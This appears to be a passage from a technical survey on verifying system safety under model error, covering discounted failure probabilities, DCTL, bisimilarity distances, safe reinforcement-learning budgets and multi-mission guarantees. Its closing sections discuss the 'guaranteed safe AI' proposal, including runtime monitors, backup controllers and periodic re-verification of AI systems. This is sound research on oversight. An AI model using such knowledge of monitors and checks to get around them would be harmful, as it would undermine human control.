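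Lobel and Parr also show that the simulation lemma is the first-order approximation to their bound when both errors are small. Any better bound therefore has to be nonlinear in the errors. Their counterpart for undiscounted rewards over T steps is

T − (1−ε_R)(1−(1−ε)^T)/ε.

This gives the earlier figure of 368 miscounted failed steps for ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000. The older recursive argument gives 499.5 for the same case.

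### Why a single failure costs only one factor of 1/(1−γ)

In the recursive proof for a discounted sum of rewards, one wrong transition can affect the reward at every later step, so it can change the value by up to 1/(1−γ). In the proof for R_γ, a wrong transition can at most turn a run that never fails into one that fails immediately, so it can change the value by at most 1. The error in R_γ is therefore at most about ε/(1−γ), while the error in a discounted sum of rewards can be about ε/(1−γ)².

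The additional factor comes back if the verifier charges a cost of 1 for every step spent in a failed state. If failure is permanent, a run that fails at step τ then costs

γ^τ + γ^(τ+1) + … = γ^τ/(1−γ).

The expected total cost is R_γ/(1−γ), so its error is larger by the same factor. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, a worst-case error of 0.090 in R_γ becomes an error of 9.0 in the total cost. The largest possible value also grows, from 1 to 100, so the relative error is the same. A verifier who applies the simulation lemma to the total cost must multiply the resulting bound by 1−γ to bound the error in R_γ. Without this step, the bound would be 9.9, although the error in a probability can't exceed 1.

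As over a fixed horizon, choosing the policy with the lowest modelled value can double the error, here to 0.18.

### Measuring the model's average error

All these bounds use the largest error over all states and actions. As Luo and colleagues point out, this error is hard to control or even to estimate for a model fitted to data. They therefore give a second simulation lemma based on the average error over the data. It measures error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the true and modelled probabilities. For rewards of at most 1, the bound is

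|V − V̂| ≤ √2 · γ√ε_m/(1−γ)² + 2√2 · √ε_π/(1−γ)²,

where ε_m is the average KL divergence between the true and modelled next-state distributions. The other error, ε_π, limits how far the policy under evaluation may differ from the policy that collected the data.

This bound also grows quadratically with the effective horizon, and its square roots make it weak. At γ = 0.99, an average KL divergence of one in a million still allows an error of 14 out of a possible 100, even if the two policies are identical. If the true system can make a transition to which the model gives probability zero, the KL divergence at that state is infinite and the bound gives no protection. The error measured on data that don't contain the transition can still look small.

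Average accuracy is also a poor guide when someone uses the model to choose a policy. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) argue that a powerful optimizer will find and exploit the model's mistakes. They therefore train the model against an adversary that looks for the policy with the largest difference between its true and modelled values. They prove that finding this policy is equivalent to a standard reinforcement-learning problem whose reward is a one-step measure of the model's error. In experiments on continuous control tasks, the method reduced prediction error in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

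Their bound on the average difference in value has the same factor of 1/(1−γ)² as the simulation lemma when the KL divergence is averaged per visit. The stated factor is only 1/(1−γ)^(3/2) because they sum the KL divergence over all discounted visits, which have a total weight of 1/(1−γ). The method is attractive for safety verification mainly because it concentrates on the errors that an optimized policy would exploit. However, the adversary can expose a missed transition only if someone has run the real system often enough to observe it, so the method still needs those clean observations.

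### Discounting in formal verification

Discounting entered formal verification as a way to make temporal properties less sensitive to modelling errors. De Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar (2003), in *Discounting the future in systems theory*, defined discounted versions of the ω-regular properties, a broad class of requirements on infinite runs that includes "never fail" and "answer every request eventually". Their theory covers probabilistic systems, ordinary transition systems and games between several components. They were motivated partly by the idea that late failures may matter less, but they also list two mathematical advantages. Small changes to a system cause only small changes in the values of its discounted properties, and an algorithm can compute these values to any desired precision.

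Value iteration shows why the precision result holds for R_γ. After n passes, the failures not yet counted have a total weight of less than γ^n. With γ = 0.99, this weight falls below 0.001 in fewer than 700 passes for any system. Without a discount, the number of passes needed can be arbitrarily large, because a system may take a very long time to fail.

When ε is small, the error in R_γ can be as large as γ/(1−γ) times ε in the worst case. This multiplier is 99 at γ = 0.99 and 999 at γ = 0.999, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Any discount factor below 1 removes the jump, but when the factor is close to 1, a small model error can still cause a large error in R_γ.

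*Model checking discounted temporal properties* (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2004) introduced a logic based on this idea. The logic, DCTL, is a discounted form of computation tree logic (CTL), which describes the possible futures of a system. A DCTL formula has a value between 0 and 1 instead of being true or false. "A and B" has the smaller of the two values, and "A or B" has the larger. On a single run, "eventually A" has the highest discounted value of A. "Always A" has the lowest value of A, with later violations counting less. Another operator takes a discounted average of the values along the run.

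Jansen (2013), in *More or Less True*, asks whether a coffee machine that should pour at least 150 ml violates its specification if it once pours 149 ml. With graded values between 0 and 1, this can count as a slight shortfall. But graded values alone do not remove the jump, since R∞ also lies between 0 and 1 and still jumps from 0 to 1. The discount limits the effect of errors that the system can repeat forever.

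In the 2005 journal version, de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues compare two ways to evaluate DCTL formulas. The path semantics assigns a value to each complete run and then averages over runs. The fixpoint semantics uses a recursive equation, in which the value of "eventually A" is the larger of A's current value and γ times the formula's average value at the next state. Both give R_γ if A means "the system has failed", but they can differ if A measures how serious a fault is.

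Suppose the severity is 0.5 now and will be either 1 or 0 from the next step on, with equal probability, and γ = 0.8. In the path semantics, half the runs have value 0.8 and half have value 0.5, so the average is 0.65. The fixpoint semantics takes the larger of 0.5 and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which gives 0.5. The two semantics agree for ordinary CTL, so a verifier has to choose between them only after introducing discounts. The 2023 paper *Discounting in Strategy Logic* extends discounting to a logic for agents that may cooperate or compete.

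Under the fixpoint semantics, the bound for R_γ also extends to nested DCTL formulas that combine facts about states using "and", "or", "not", "eventually" and "always", with no discount factor above γ. Taking a minimum or maximum never increases the largest error among its inputs. For "eventually A", the value comes either from A in the current state or from the next states, where the earlier inequality for Δ applies. The error is therefore at most the larger of the error in A and γε/(1−γ(1−ε)), however deeply the operators are nested. With the averaging operator, however, errors can build up when one average contains another. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the bound rises from 0.090 for one average to 0.17 for two.

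### Distances between Markov chains

Verifiers usually merge states of a Markov chain that are bisimilar, meaning they have the same label, such as "working" or "failed", and the same probability of moving to each group of bisimilar states. The probabilistic bisimilarity distance, which is 0 for bisimilar states, extends this idea to states that behave almost alike. It is the smallest probability, over all ways of coupling runs from the two states, that the runs ever show different labels.

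This distance has no time limit, so it can jump in the same way as R∞. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can jump even without a missed transition.

In their example, one chain tosses a fair coin forever and the other tosses a coin that lands on tails with probability 0.5 + ε. The same transitions are possible in both chains, but the distance between them jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as ε is positive. If each tails scores a point and each heads loses one, the biased coin's score eventually grows without limit, while the fair coin's score keeps returning to both high and low values. This is consistent with Chatterjee's continuity result, which applies to one fixed objective at a time. The distance is the largest difference over all formulas in a rich logic, so it can depend on longer and longer observations as ε shrinks.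 If ε is 0.001, telling the coins apart by their scores with 95% reliability takes about 2.7 million tosses.

If both coins stop after the first tails, the distance is ε/(0.5+ε), which shrinks to 0 with ε. Fatmi and colleagues generalize this case. They call two states robustly bisimilar if some coupling leads their runs to the same state with probability 1. Once the runs meet, the coupling can keep them together. Most runs meet within some finite number of steps, and a small enough change in the transition probabilities has little effect over that time. Fatmi and colleagues proved that robust bisimilarity is sufficient for continuity of the distance and conjectured that it is also necessary for bisimilar states.

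Fatmi and colleagues (2026) prove the conjecture and extend the condition to all pairs of states. The distance is continuous exactly when some coupling makes the runs meet with probability 1 minus the distance. Otherwise, some coupled runs never meet and never show different labels, and a tiny change can make their labels eventually differ. In one of the paper's examples, the distance is 1/4 and the runs meet with probability at most 1/4. The remaining half of the runs neither meet nor show different labels, and a small change raises the distance to 3/4. The distance cannot drop suddenly, so a distance computed from a slightly wrong model can be far too low but not far too high.

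The algorithm for robust bisimilarity takes time at most proportional to n^6 for a model with n states. In the 2025 experiments, it finished within a minute on 152 of 170 models and ran out of memory on ten. The bigger drawback is often that fewer states can safely be merged. For one model of a data-transmission protocol with 1,349 states, ordinary bisimilarity leaves 10 states, but robust bisimilarity leaves 711. On the slowest model to complete, which had 111,294 states, the robust method took 49 minutes and left 38,770 states, while the ordinary method took 0.2 seconds and left 81.

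Checking continuity for every pair also requires computing the distances, which limited the 2026 experiments to much smaller models. The largest in the reported results has 173 states. The continuity check usually took no longer than computing the distances, although in one case it took 253 seconds and the distances took 156. On the benchmarks where some pairs were discontinuous, the distance was continuous for 8% to 95% of pairs. Fatmi and colleagues leave open how to bound the size of a jump, and they plan to study changes that keep the same set of possible transitions.

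Discounting removes these jumps. Fatmi and colleagues credit Manfred Jaeger and colleagues with proving in 2014 that the distance is continuous when later differences count for less. For the two coins tossed forever, the discounted distance x satisfies x = γ(ε + (1−ε)x), the same equation that gives the worst case for R_γ. With ε = 0.001, the distance is 1 without a discount and 0.090 at γ = 0.99. For any chain whose next-state distributions change by at most ε, the coupling argument shows that the discounted distance between two states changes by at most 2γε/(1−γ(1−ε)), because each state can move by at most half that amount.

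## What does a discounted failure probability say about a deployed system?

R_γ is the probability that a system fails before a random end of service, where the end arrives with probability 1−γ at each step regardless of the system's condition. If a system does go out of service this way, R_γ is its failure probability. For a system that stays in service much longer than the effective horizon, R_γ can understate the failure probability by a factor of thousands.

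### The random end of service

Suppose an operator makes a random draw before each step and retires the system with probability 1−γ, whatever state it is in. R_γ is then the probability that the system fails before it is retired. Step n takes place only if the system survives n draws, which has probability γ^n. A run that would fail at step τ therefore fails in service with probability γ^τ, and a run that would never fail has probability zero. Averaging over all runs gives the expected value of γ^τ, which is R_γ. If the operator draws after each step instead, the probability of failure in service is R_γ/γ.

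The recursive equation for R_γ leads to the same interpretation. Multiplying every transition probability by γ and sending the remaining 1−γ to a harmless "retired" state gives an ordinary Markov chain whose unbounded failure probability is R_γ. Lobel and Parr likewise describe a discount as a constant chance of entering a state that the system never leaves. As in the earlier system that shut down with probability q at each step, no working state can repeat forever, so the jump disappears.

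*Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* derives the result by giving the end of service N the probability (1−γ)γ^n of equalling n. R_γ is then the probability that τ is at most N. Summing over the possible values of N gives

R_γ = (1−γ)(R_0 + γR_1 + γ²R_2 + …),

so R_γ is a weighted average of the fixed-horizon probabilities. At γ = 0.99, horizons shorter than 100 steps have 63% of the weight, and horizons of 500 steps or more have less than 1%.

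The weights are easy to get wrong. In a remark on this equivalence, *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) uses the probability that service ends exactly at step t instead of the probability that it lasts at least that long. This adds an extra factor of 1−γ, which does not affect which policy is best but would make a failure probability 100 times too small at γ = 0.99.

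*Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) traces the equivalence to Derman in 1970 and cautions that it holds only in expectation. Suppose a system is certain to fail at step 1,000. At γ = 0.99, γ^τ is about 0.00004 in every run. A simulation with random retirement records a failure only about once in 23,000 runs, so it needs far more runs than weighting each failure by γ^τ.

### Which deployments end this way?

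The random end describes a system that leaves service at a steady rate for outside reasons. For example, a company might withdraw 1% of its delivery robots each day to make room for a new model. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) lists this and a real preference for earlier rewards as the two cases in which γ is a fact about the environment. It also notes that a constant γ may be inaccurate when termination depends on the state or the action.

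The error from such dependence can be large. Suppose a healthy system degrades with probability 0.001 per step, a degraded one fails with probability 0.01 per step, and the operator retires a system with probability 0.01 per step. If retirement is equally likely in both states, the probability of failing in service is 0.045, which is R_γ at γ = 0.99. If the operator can retire only healthy systems, perhaps because degraded ones stop responding to commands, the probability is 0.090. If the operator retires every system as soon as it degrades, the probability is 0.

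The discounted probability doesn't fit a fixed mission either. Suppose a drone flies for 1,000 steps and its only risk of failure is a 2% chance of crashing when it lands at the last step. Its failure probability is 0.02. With γ = 0.999, which gives an effective horizon of 1,000 steps, R_γ is 0.0074, because the imagined service ends before the landing in 63% of cases.

Discounting by γ treats a system with no planned end as if it had one. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) points out that people often mistake the discounted setting for an infinite horizon, although the process ends after about 1/(1−γ) steps on average.

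Even a constant retirement rate leads to a single γ only if someone knows the rate. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives what happens if the rate is uncertain and follows a gamma distribution with parameters a and b. The chance of still being in service at time t is then

1/(1 + t/b)^a,

which falls much more slowly than γ^t. With a = 1 and b = 100 steps, the average retirement rate is 0.01 per step, but the system has a 9% chance of still running at step 1,000. With a rate known to be 0.01, the chance is 0.004%. The difference comes from the possibility that the true rate is much lower than expected and the system stays in service for a very long time.

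### Late failures and reversed rankings

Discounting never increases a failure probability, so it can make a system look safer than it is. The system that is certain to fail at step 1,000 has R_0.99 = 0.00004 and would pass a tolerance of one in 10,000.

The same bias makes the discounted value a cautious estimate of the probability that a system reaches a goal. The discounted probability of success is at most the true one, so a system with a discounted value of 0.9 succeeds at least 90% of the time. The earlier vehicle, which docks with probability 0.1 per step, is certain to dock eventually, but its discounted value is 0.91 at γ = 0.99. If the mission ends when the vehicle docks, the probability that it fails before docking is at most one minus this value, or 0.09.

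Discounting gives a cautious estimate of a policy's probability of success, but choosing the policy with the highest estimate can still favor a riskier one. Suppose one route reaches its destination at step 10 with probability 0.95 and otherwise crashes, while another always arrives at step 100. At γ = 0.99 their discounted values are 0.86 and 0.37, so a planner that maximizes discounted value takes the route with a 5% chance of crashing. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that this distortion comes from episodes that end early. If every episode lasts exactly H steps and the reward comes at the end, discounting multiplies every policy's value by the same γ^H and does not change their ranking.

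For failure, the distortion can reverse the ranking of a fairly safe policy and a hopeless one:

- Policy A fails at the first step with probability 1% and otherwise never fails. Its R_0.99 is 0.0099.
- Policy B is certain to fail at step 500. Its R_0.99 is 0.0066.

A verifier who wants the lowest R_γ picks B. This is the right choice if the operator retires 1% of the remaining systems at every step, since only 0.7% would still be in service at step 500. If the system stays in service, B is 100 times more likely to fail than A. R_γ ranks A as safer than B once γ exceeds 0.9908, which lengthens the effective horizon from 100 steps to 109. But for any γ below 1, a policy that is certain to fail will still have a lower R_γ than A if the failure comes late enough.

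Discounted specifications can also reward failure. Alur et al. (2023) consider the requirement "always p, and eventually not p", which no run can satisfy. If p first becomes false at step k, the run's discounted value is the smaller of 1−γ^k and γ^k. At γ = 0.99, the best policy keeps p true for 69 steps and then makes it false, for a value of about 0.5. Nobody would write this specification on purpose, but a long list of requirements could contain a similar conflict that is harder to notice.

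### Recovering a fixed-horizon probability

A small R_γ does limit the probability of an early failure. On every run that fails by step T, γ^τ is at least γ^T, so R_γ is at least γ^T times R_T. Therefore

R_T ≤ R_γ / γ^T.

At the effective horizon, the factor 1/γ^T is about e, or 2.7, and it continues to grow exponentially as T increases. The table gives its values for γ = 0.99.

| T | 1/γ^T | Largest possible R_T if R_γ = 0.001 |
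|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 0.0027 |
| 200 | 7.5 | 0.0075 |
| 300 | 20 | 0.020 |
| 500 | 152 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 23,000 | 1 (no information) |

With R_0.99 = 0.001, the bound becomes uninformative after 687 steps. Making R_0.99 ten times smaller extends this by only 229 steps. No better bound is possible from R_γ alone, since the two sides are equal when every failure happens exactly at step T. Knowing more about the system can give a much tighter estimate. If the failure rate is constant, for example, R_0.99 = 0.001 implies that R_500 is 0.005, whereas the bound only shows that it is at most 0.15.

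The conversion also magnifies model error. With ε = 0.00001, the modelled R_0.99 can be wrong by 0.001, which becomes an error of 0.15 in the bound on R_500. Calculating R_500 directly from the same model gives an error of at most 0.005. So it makes sense to derive the bound from R_γ only when R_γ is already available, or when a learning algorithm can work only with discounted quantities.

### Discount factors in clock time

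A discount factor applies to each step, so its meaning in seconds depends on how often the system acts. At 10 decisions a second, γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of about 10 seconds. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter measure of the horizon, the number of steps that contain all but a chosen share of the discount's total weight. For a share of 1%, this is 459 steps, or 46 seconds. If an engineer speeds the controller up to 100 decisions a second and leaves γ at 0.99, both horizons shrink to a tenth of their length in seconds.

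An hour at 10 decisions a second is 36,000 steps, so covering it requires a γ of about 0.99997. The table shows the largest model error ε that keeps the error in R_γ below 0.01. The last column shows how much clean operation is needed to establish that ε with 95% confidence, for a single state where only data can rule out a missed transition.

| Look-ahead | γ | Largest ε | Clean operation needed |
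|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.99 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 50 minutes |
| 1 hour | 0.99997 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 300 hours |
| 1 day | 0.9999988 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 300 days |
| 1 year | 0.999999997 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 300 years |

For an error of α = 0.01, the clean operation required is always 300 times the look-ahead, because 3/α = 300. Even these discount factors give a failure at the end of the look-ahead only 37% of full weight. For a failure after one hour to count at 90%, γ has to be about 0.999997, which increases the clean operation required from 300 hours (12.5 days) to about 120 days.

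### Do later failures matter less?

De Alfaro and colleagues argue that, for a system meant to run indefinitely, a possible bug in the distant future is "less troubling than a potential bug today". They point out that discounting is a basic tool in economics. They could be right for at least three reasons: someone may repair the system before it fails, new information may arrive in time, and people generally give less weight to a later harm than to an immediate one.

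The argument from repair is strongest when fixes arrive at a constant rate, regardless of the system's condition. R_γ is then the probability that the current version fails before its replacement arrives. But the replacement can fail too. If each version has R_γ = 0.01 and versions fail independently, a product with 100 versions has a 63% chance of at least one failure. A tolerance that seems strict for one version may therefore allow far too high a failure probability across all of them.

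The verifier can use new information by repeating the calculation while the system runs. For the system that is certain to fail at step 1,000, R_0.99 calculated from the current state rises above 0.01 when 458 steps remain. At 10 decisions a second, this gives the operator 46 seconds to act. If stopping takes five seconds, the late failure was less urgent at the start. The warning is useless if nobody can prevent the failure by then. A missed transition produces no warning, because repeating the calculation with the same model gives the same answer.

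The economic argument does not support the discount factors that people use in practice. At 10 decisions a second, an interest rate of 3% a year corresponds to a γ about one part in ten billion below 1. With γ = 0.99, the weight of a failure halves for every seven seconds it is delayed. No ordinary time preference is that steep, so people must choose this value for another reason, usually because it is convenient for the learning algorithm.

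A more basic objection is that some harm is irreversible. A death in two minutes is as bad as a death now. At γ = 0.99 and 10 decisions a second, however, a certain death after 100 seconds counts for less than a one-in-10,000 chance of a death at the next step. Delay has some value because people would rather live longer, but not enough to justify this ranking. The claim by De Alfaro and colleagues is convincing for a bug that engineers can patch, but much less so for a fatal failure.

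If the system may go out of service before it fails, γ should come from its measured retirement rate. If later harm matters less than earlier harm, the analyst should choose a yearly discount rate and justify it. For many physical systems, either approach would give a γ much closer to 1 than 0.99 is, which would place much stricter limits on model error.

### Discounted cost budgets in safe reinforcement learning

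Researchers who train controllers by reinforcement learning often maximize reward while keeping the expected discounted sum of a safety cost below a limit d. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways to state a safety constraint and list this among the most popular. Well-known algorithms such as constrained policy optimization (CPO) use it, partly because the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward. A direct limit on R_T, which Wachi et al. call a joint chance constraint, is much harder to optimize.

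The limit a budget places on failure depends on how the cost is defined. If the system incurs a cost of 1 only when it first fails, the expected cost is R_γ. If failure is permanent and each failed step costs 1, the expected cost is R_γ/(1−γ), as shown earlier, so a budget of 1 at γ = 0.99 means that R_γ is at most 0.01. If the system can leave the unsafe states, the same budget allows every run to enter them once, so it does not bound the probability of at least one violation.

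Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) use the one-off cost in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*. They write the constraint as a weighted average of the probabilities of staying safe over different horizons, which is equivalent to the earlier average of R_T except for one factor of γ from how they count steps. During training, a backup policy takes over whenever the learner proposes an action that looks too dangerous compared with the backup policy's own choice. The final policy's discounted failure probability is at most the backup policy's plus the learner's remaining optimization error. If both are 0.001 and γ = 0.99, then R_γ ≤ 0.002, which allows a failure probability of up to 0.0055 over 100 steps and 0.30 over 500.

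Two published results convert a budget that counts every unsafe step into a fixed-horizon guarantee. Paternain and colleagues prove that if the expected discounted number of unsafe steps is at most γ^T·δ, the system stays safe up to step T with probability at least 1−δ. This budget makes the right-hand side of the bound R_T ≤ R_γ/γ^T at most δ. They state that the result does not guarantee safety for all time.

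The theorem guarantees that some policy meets the budget only if there is a policy whose unbounded failure probability is at most γ^T(1−γ)δ. This condition is strict. For δ = 0.01, T = 500 and γ = 0.99, the bound is less than one in a million, so the theorem guarantees a policy that is 99% safe for 500 steps only when there is a policy that is almost perfectly safe forever. Other policies may still meet the budget, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

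Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from the budget that would be right without discounting. To limit the failure probability to δ over steps 0 to T, they allow an average of δ/(T+1) unsafe steps per step, and then discount both the violations and the allowance. They prove that the failure probability can exceed δ by at most

δT(1−γ)/(2γ^T).

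For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the exact form of their bound allows a failure probability of 0.017 over 100 steps and 0.30 over 500. For an exact guarantee, they tighten the allowance, which limits discounted unsafe steps to γ^T·δ, as in the 2019 theorem. At 500 steps, the tightened allowance is 30 times smaller than the original. They discount anyway because it worked better in their experiments, which included a humanoid robot and a small drone, and they acknowledge that the practical version does not meet every assumption of their theory.

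Both conversions give sufficient conditions that can be far stricter than necessary. For example, a permanent failure halfway through a 100-step run adds about 50 unsafe steps. Even without discounting, limiting the expected number of unsafe steps to 0.01 then requires the probability of such a failure to be at most about 0.0002, although the aim was only to keep the failure probability within 0.01. Counting only the first unsafe step in each run avoids this problem.

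Other researchers limit the probability that a run's discounted cost exceeds the budget, instead of limiting the average cost. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) requires the cost to stay within the budget d with probability at least 1−δ. A run that fails late enough still meets the budget. If a permanent failure costs 1 per step, d = 1 and γ = 0.99, this includes any run that fails at step 459 or later. The constraint is therefore equivalent to R_458 ≤ δ, and it allows every run to fail after step 458. Wachi and colleagues describe a stricter version that requires runs to stay within budget with probability 1. With the same numbers, it rules out failure through step 458 and allows it afterward.

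A budget rules out late failures only if it is zero. For any γ between 0 and 1, R_γ is 0 exactly when R∞ is 0, so a policy that meets a zero budget in the real system, not just in the model, has zero probability of ever failing.

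## What does a fixed-horizon guarantee say about a deployment that continues?

A guarantee that R_T is at most α covers one run of T steps under a fixed policy, starting from any state in a set the verifier has checked. Laurenti and Lahijanian define the probability of staying safe as the lowest value over this set, so the guarantee holds even from the worst starting state. A safe run can end anywhere in the safe set, including a state from which it is bound to fail at step T+1.

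If the mission ends at step T, with the system switched off and out of danger, a guarantee up to T is enough. But many systems keep running. Laurenti and Lahijanian point out that the horizon can be the length of a long-term plan or only the look-ahead of a controller that keeps replanning. They describe the restriction to a finite horizon as "without loss of generality", and Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, call it "not limiting". One reason for the restriction, as noted earlier, is that unbounded noise can make eventual failure certain. That is a good reason not to ask for R∞, but the operator still has to choose T, and the guarantee doesn't cover any step after the chosen T.

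### Failing just after the horizon

Suppose policy A fails with probability 0.0001 at every step, while policy B is safe for 1,000 steps but certain to fail at step 1,001.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| R_T, T = 1,000 | 0.095 | 0 |
| R_T, T = 1,001 | 0.095 | 1 |
| R_T, T = 10,000 | 0.632 | 1 |
| R_γ, γ = 0.999 | 0.091 | 0.367 |

A check at T = 1,000 with a tolerance of 0.05 rejects policy A and accepts policy B. If the system keeps running, A has a 90% chance of getting past step 1,001, while B has no chance. Extending the horizon by one step reverses the ranking, but for any T there is a policy like B that fails at step T + 1.

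The discounted probability with the same effective horizon ranks the two policies correctly. As shown earlier, however, it can also rank a policy that is certain to fail above one that might not, if the certain failure comes late enough.

This result follows from the backward recursion for R_T, which at the last step assigns 1 to every failed state and 0 to every other state, whether the system is parked or about to crash. A policy that minimizes R_T may therefore leave the system in a bad position. Suppose a car is five steps from a wall, needs three steps to stop, and has a 0.1% chance of skidding into another car if it brakes. With a four-step horizon, the failure probability is 0.001 for braking and 0 for driving on. But after four steps of driving on, the car is one step from the wall and can no longer stop in time.

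Recalculating at every step solves this particular problem. One step later the car is four steps from the wall, so the collision falls within the horizon while there is still time to brake. With a two-step horizon, the calculation would not include the collision until the car was two steps from the wall, which is too late to brake. A replanning controller therefore needs a horizon at least as long as the time it takes to reach safety. Even then, the R_T it calculates at any one moment isn't the failure probability of the whole deployment.

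### A rule for successive missions

The verifier can treat a longer deployment as K missions of T steps each, but this requires information about the state in which each mission ends. Let C be the certified starting set. Suppose that from every state in C, the system fails within T steps with probability at most α, and survives but ends outside C with probability at most β.

A mission that starts in C either fails, ends outside C or ends in C, ready for the next mission. The last outcome has probability at least 1−α−β, so all K missions end well with probability at least (1−α−β)^K. The probability of any failure is therefore at most

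1 − (1−α−β)^K ≤ K(α+β).

Where the final mission ends doesn't matter, so the bound can be tightened to Kα + (K−1)β. For policy A, C is its single working state and β is 0, so the bound for two missions of 1,000 steps is 0.19, compared with a true value of 0.18. Policy B has α = 0 and β = 1, so the bound is 0 for one mission and 1 for two, both equal to the true values.

The missions don't have to be independent, but α and β must hold from every state in C whatever happened earlier. This requires the state to include everything that affects the risk. If a robot's model tracks its position but not the wear on its brakes, the risk from the same position can rise as the brakes wear, and the fiftieth mission may be much more dangerous than the first.

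Finding a C with a small β can be difficult. One of Laurenti and Lahijanian's examples is a number that starts between −0.25 and 0.25 and moves at each step by Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1. It fails if it leaves the interval from −1 to 1. Their certificate for ten steps guarantees survival with probability at least 0.8275, so α is about 0.17. Nothing pulls the number back towards the middle, so from a start at 0.25 it ends outside the starting interval more than half the time. For two missions, the rule gives a bound of about 0.9, while the true probability of failing within 20 steps from that start is about 0.07. Most of the excess comes from treating every handover outside the starting interval as a failure.

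The rule is much more useful when the controller steers the system back. The earlier controller halves the deviation at each step, with noise of standard deviation 0.08. If C is the interval from −0.25 to 0.25 and a mission lasts 1,000 steps, β is 0.007, and the bound for a hundred missions is 0.7. Widening C to run from −0.5 to 0.5 reduces β to about 6 × 10⁻⁸ while α remains negligible, so the bound for a thousand missions is 0.00006. Only the choice of C changed, so it's worth trying several starting sets before concluding that a deployment cannot be certified.

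Sometimes the verifier can avoid handovers altogether. Mathiesen and colleagues train a neural network to act as a barrier function, which is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If its value is at most b in the starting set and its expected value rises by at most c per step in the safe set, the probability of failure within H steps is at most

b + cH.

With b = 0.01 and c = 0.00001, the bound is 0.02 for 1,000 steps. For ten missions of 1,000 steps, it would be 0.2 plus the handover losses, because each mission adds b again. Applying the same barrier function directly to 10,000 steps gives 0.11, but this works only if the policy and the noise stay the same throughout.

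Even a good certificate for one mission can give a weak guarantee over several. For a model of a moving vehicle, Mathiesen and colleagues certify an 87% chance of staying safe, where an older method certified 0% or failed to finish. If every mission had this certificate and ended back in the starting set, the guaranteed chance of staying safe through five missions would be just under 50%.

### Model error adds up across missions

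So far α and β have been true probabilities. If the verifier calculates them from a model with error ε, each mission can add up to Tε to their sum, by the earlier coupling bound. "Fails or ends outside C" is a single event within T steps, so the error counts once per mission. The bound for the whole deployment becomes

K(α+β) + KTε.

KT is the total number of steps, so dividing a deployment into shorter missions does not change the last term. The table shows three ways to divide a million steps, with ε = 10⁻⁷ and β = 10⁻⁵.

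| Missions K | Steps per mission T | Error per mission, Tε | Total error, KTε | Handover loss, Kβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 1 |

The ten-step certificates are the worst basis for a claim about the full deployment, even though they look the most accurate. Their errors add up to the same 0.1, and the handover loss makes the total bound useless.

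*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the same arithmetic. It proposes that the developer of a safety-critical AI system supply a model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and either a proof that the system meets the specification in the model or a bound on the probability that it does. In a footnote, the paper considers a specification that covers n steps and a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The paper concludes that a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1−ε)^n. For ε = 10⁻⁶, this bound is 0.999 over 1,000 steps and 0.37 over a million.

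The footnote is meant as a very simple example, and model error need not take the form of a constant chance per step. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of omitting an important failure transition and is otherwise exact. Then a policy proven safe in the model has at most a 1% chance of ever failing. This kind of argument could support a much longer deployment, but someone has to justify the 1%, and clean operating data only support a limit on the error per step.

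### Can re-verification between missions help?

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI system for a finite time, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless someone has verified it for redeployment. They argue that the shorter horizon makes the guarantee more reliable and the verification easier. They also want a monitor to look for signs during operation that the world model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup system to take over if the monitor finds any. They point out that switching off the main controller isn't always safe, for example when a self-driving car is in motion.

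The fallback can greatly reduce the handover loss. If it fails with probability at most σ from any state in which a mission can end, the bound for K missions falls from K(α+β) to K(α+βσ). With α = 0.0001, β = 0.01 and σ = 0.01, the exact bound for 100 missions drops from 0.64 to 0.02. However, the system may be less available, with up to a 63% chance of a forced stop during those missions. The improvement depends on the check detecting every bad ending in time. If policy B needs two steps to stop safely, a check at step 1,000 is one step too late.

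New data can also reduce ε. By the earlier 3/n bound, a 1,000-step mission that repeatedly visits one uncertain state needs an error allowance of 0.01 after 300,000 clean steps from that state, but only 0.001 after three million. Each new certificate can therefore be stronger than the last, even though the system hasn't changed.

That helps with deciding whether to continue, but it can't make the earlier missions safer. Suppose the true failure probability is one in a million per step. The system then has only a 5% chance of completing the three million clean steps that would justify the 0.001 allowance. Otherwise, it fails while the operator is collecting the data. Before the first mission, the operator therefore can't count on getting the stronger certificates that a clean record would justify.

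Data collected outside the deployment can avoid this problem. An engineer can test a drone over a net, or run an AI agent on a copy of a database, where a failure does little harm. Near misses also help if the model connects them to actual failures. But rerunning the verifier on the same model can't reveal a transition the model is missing.

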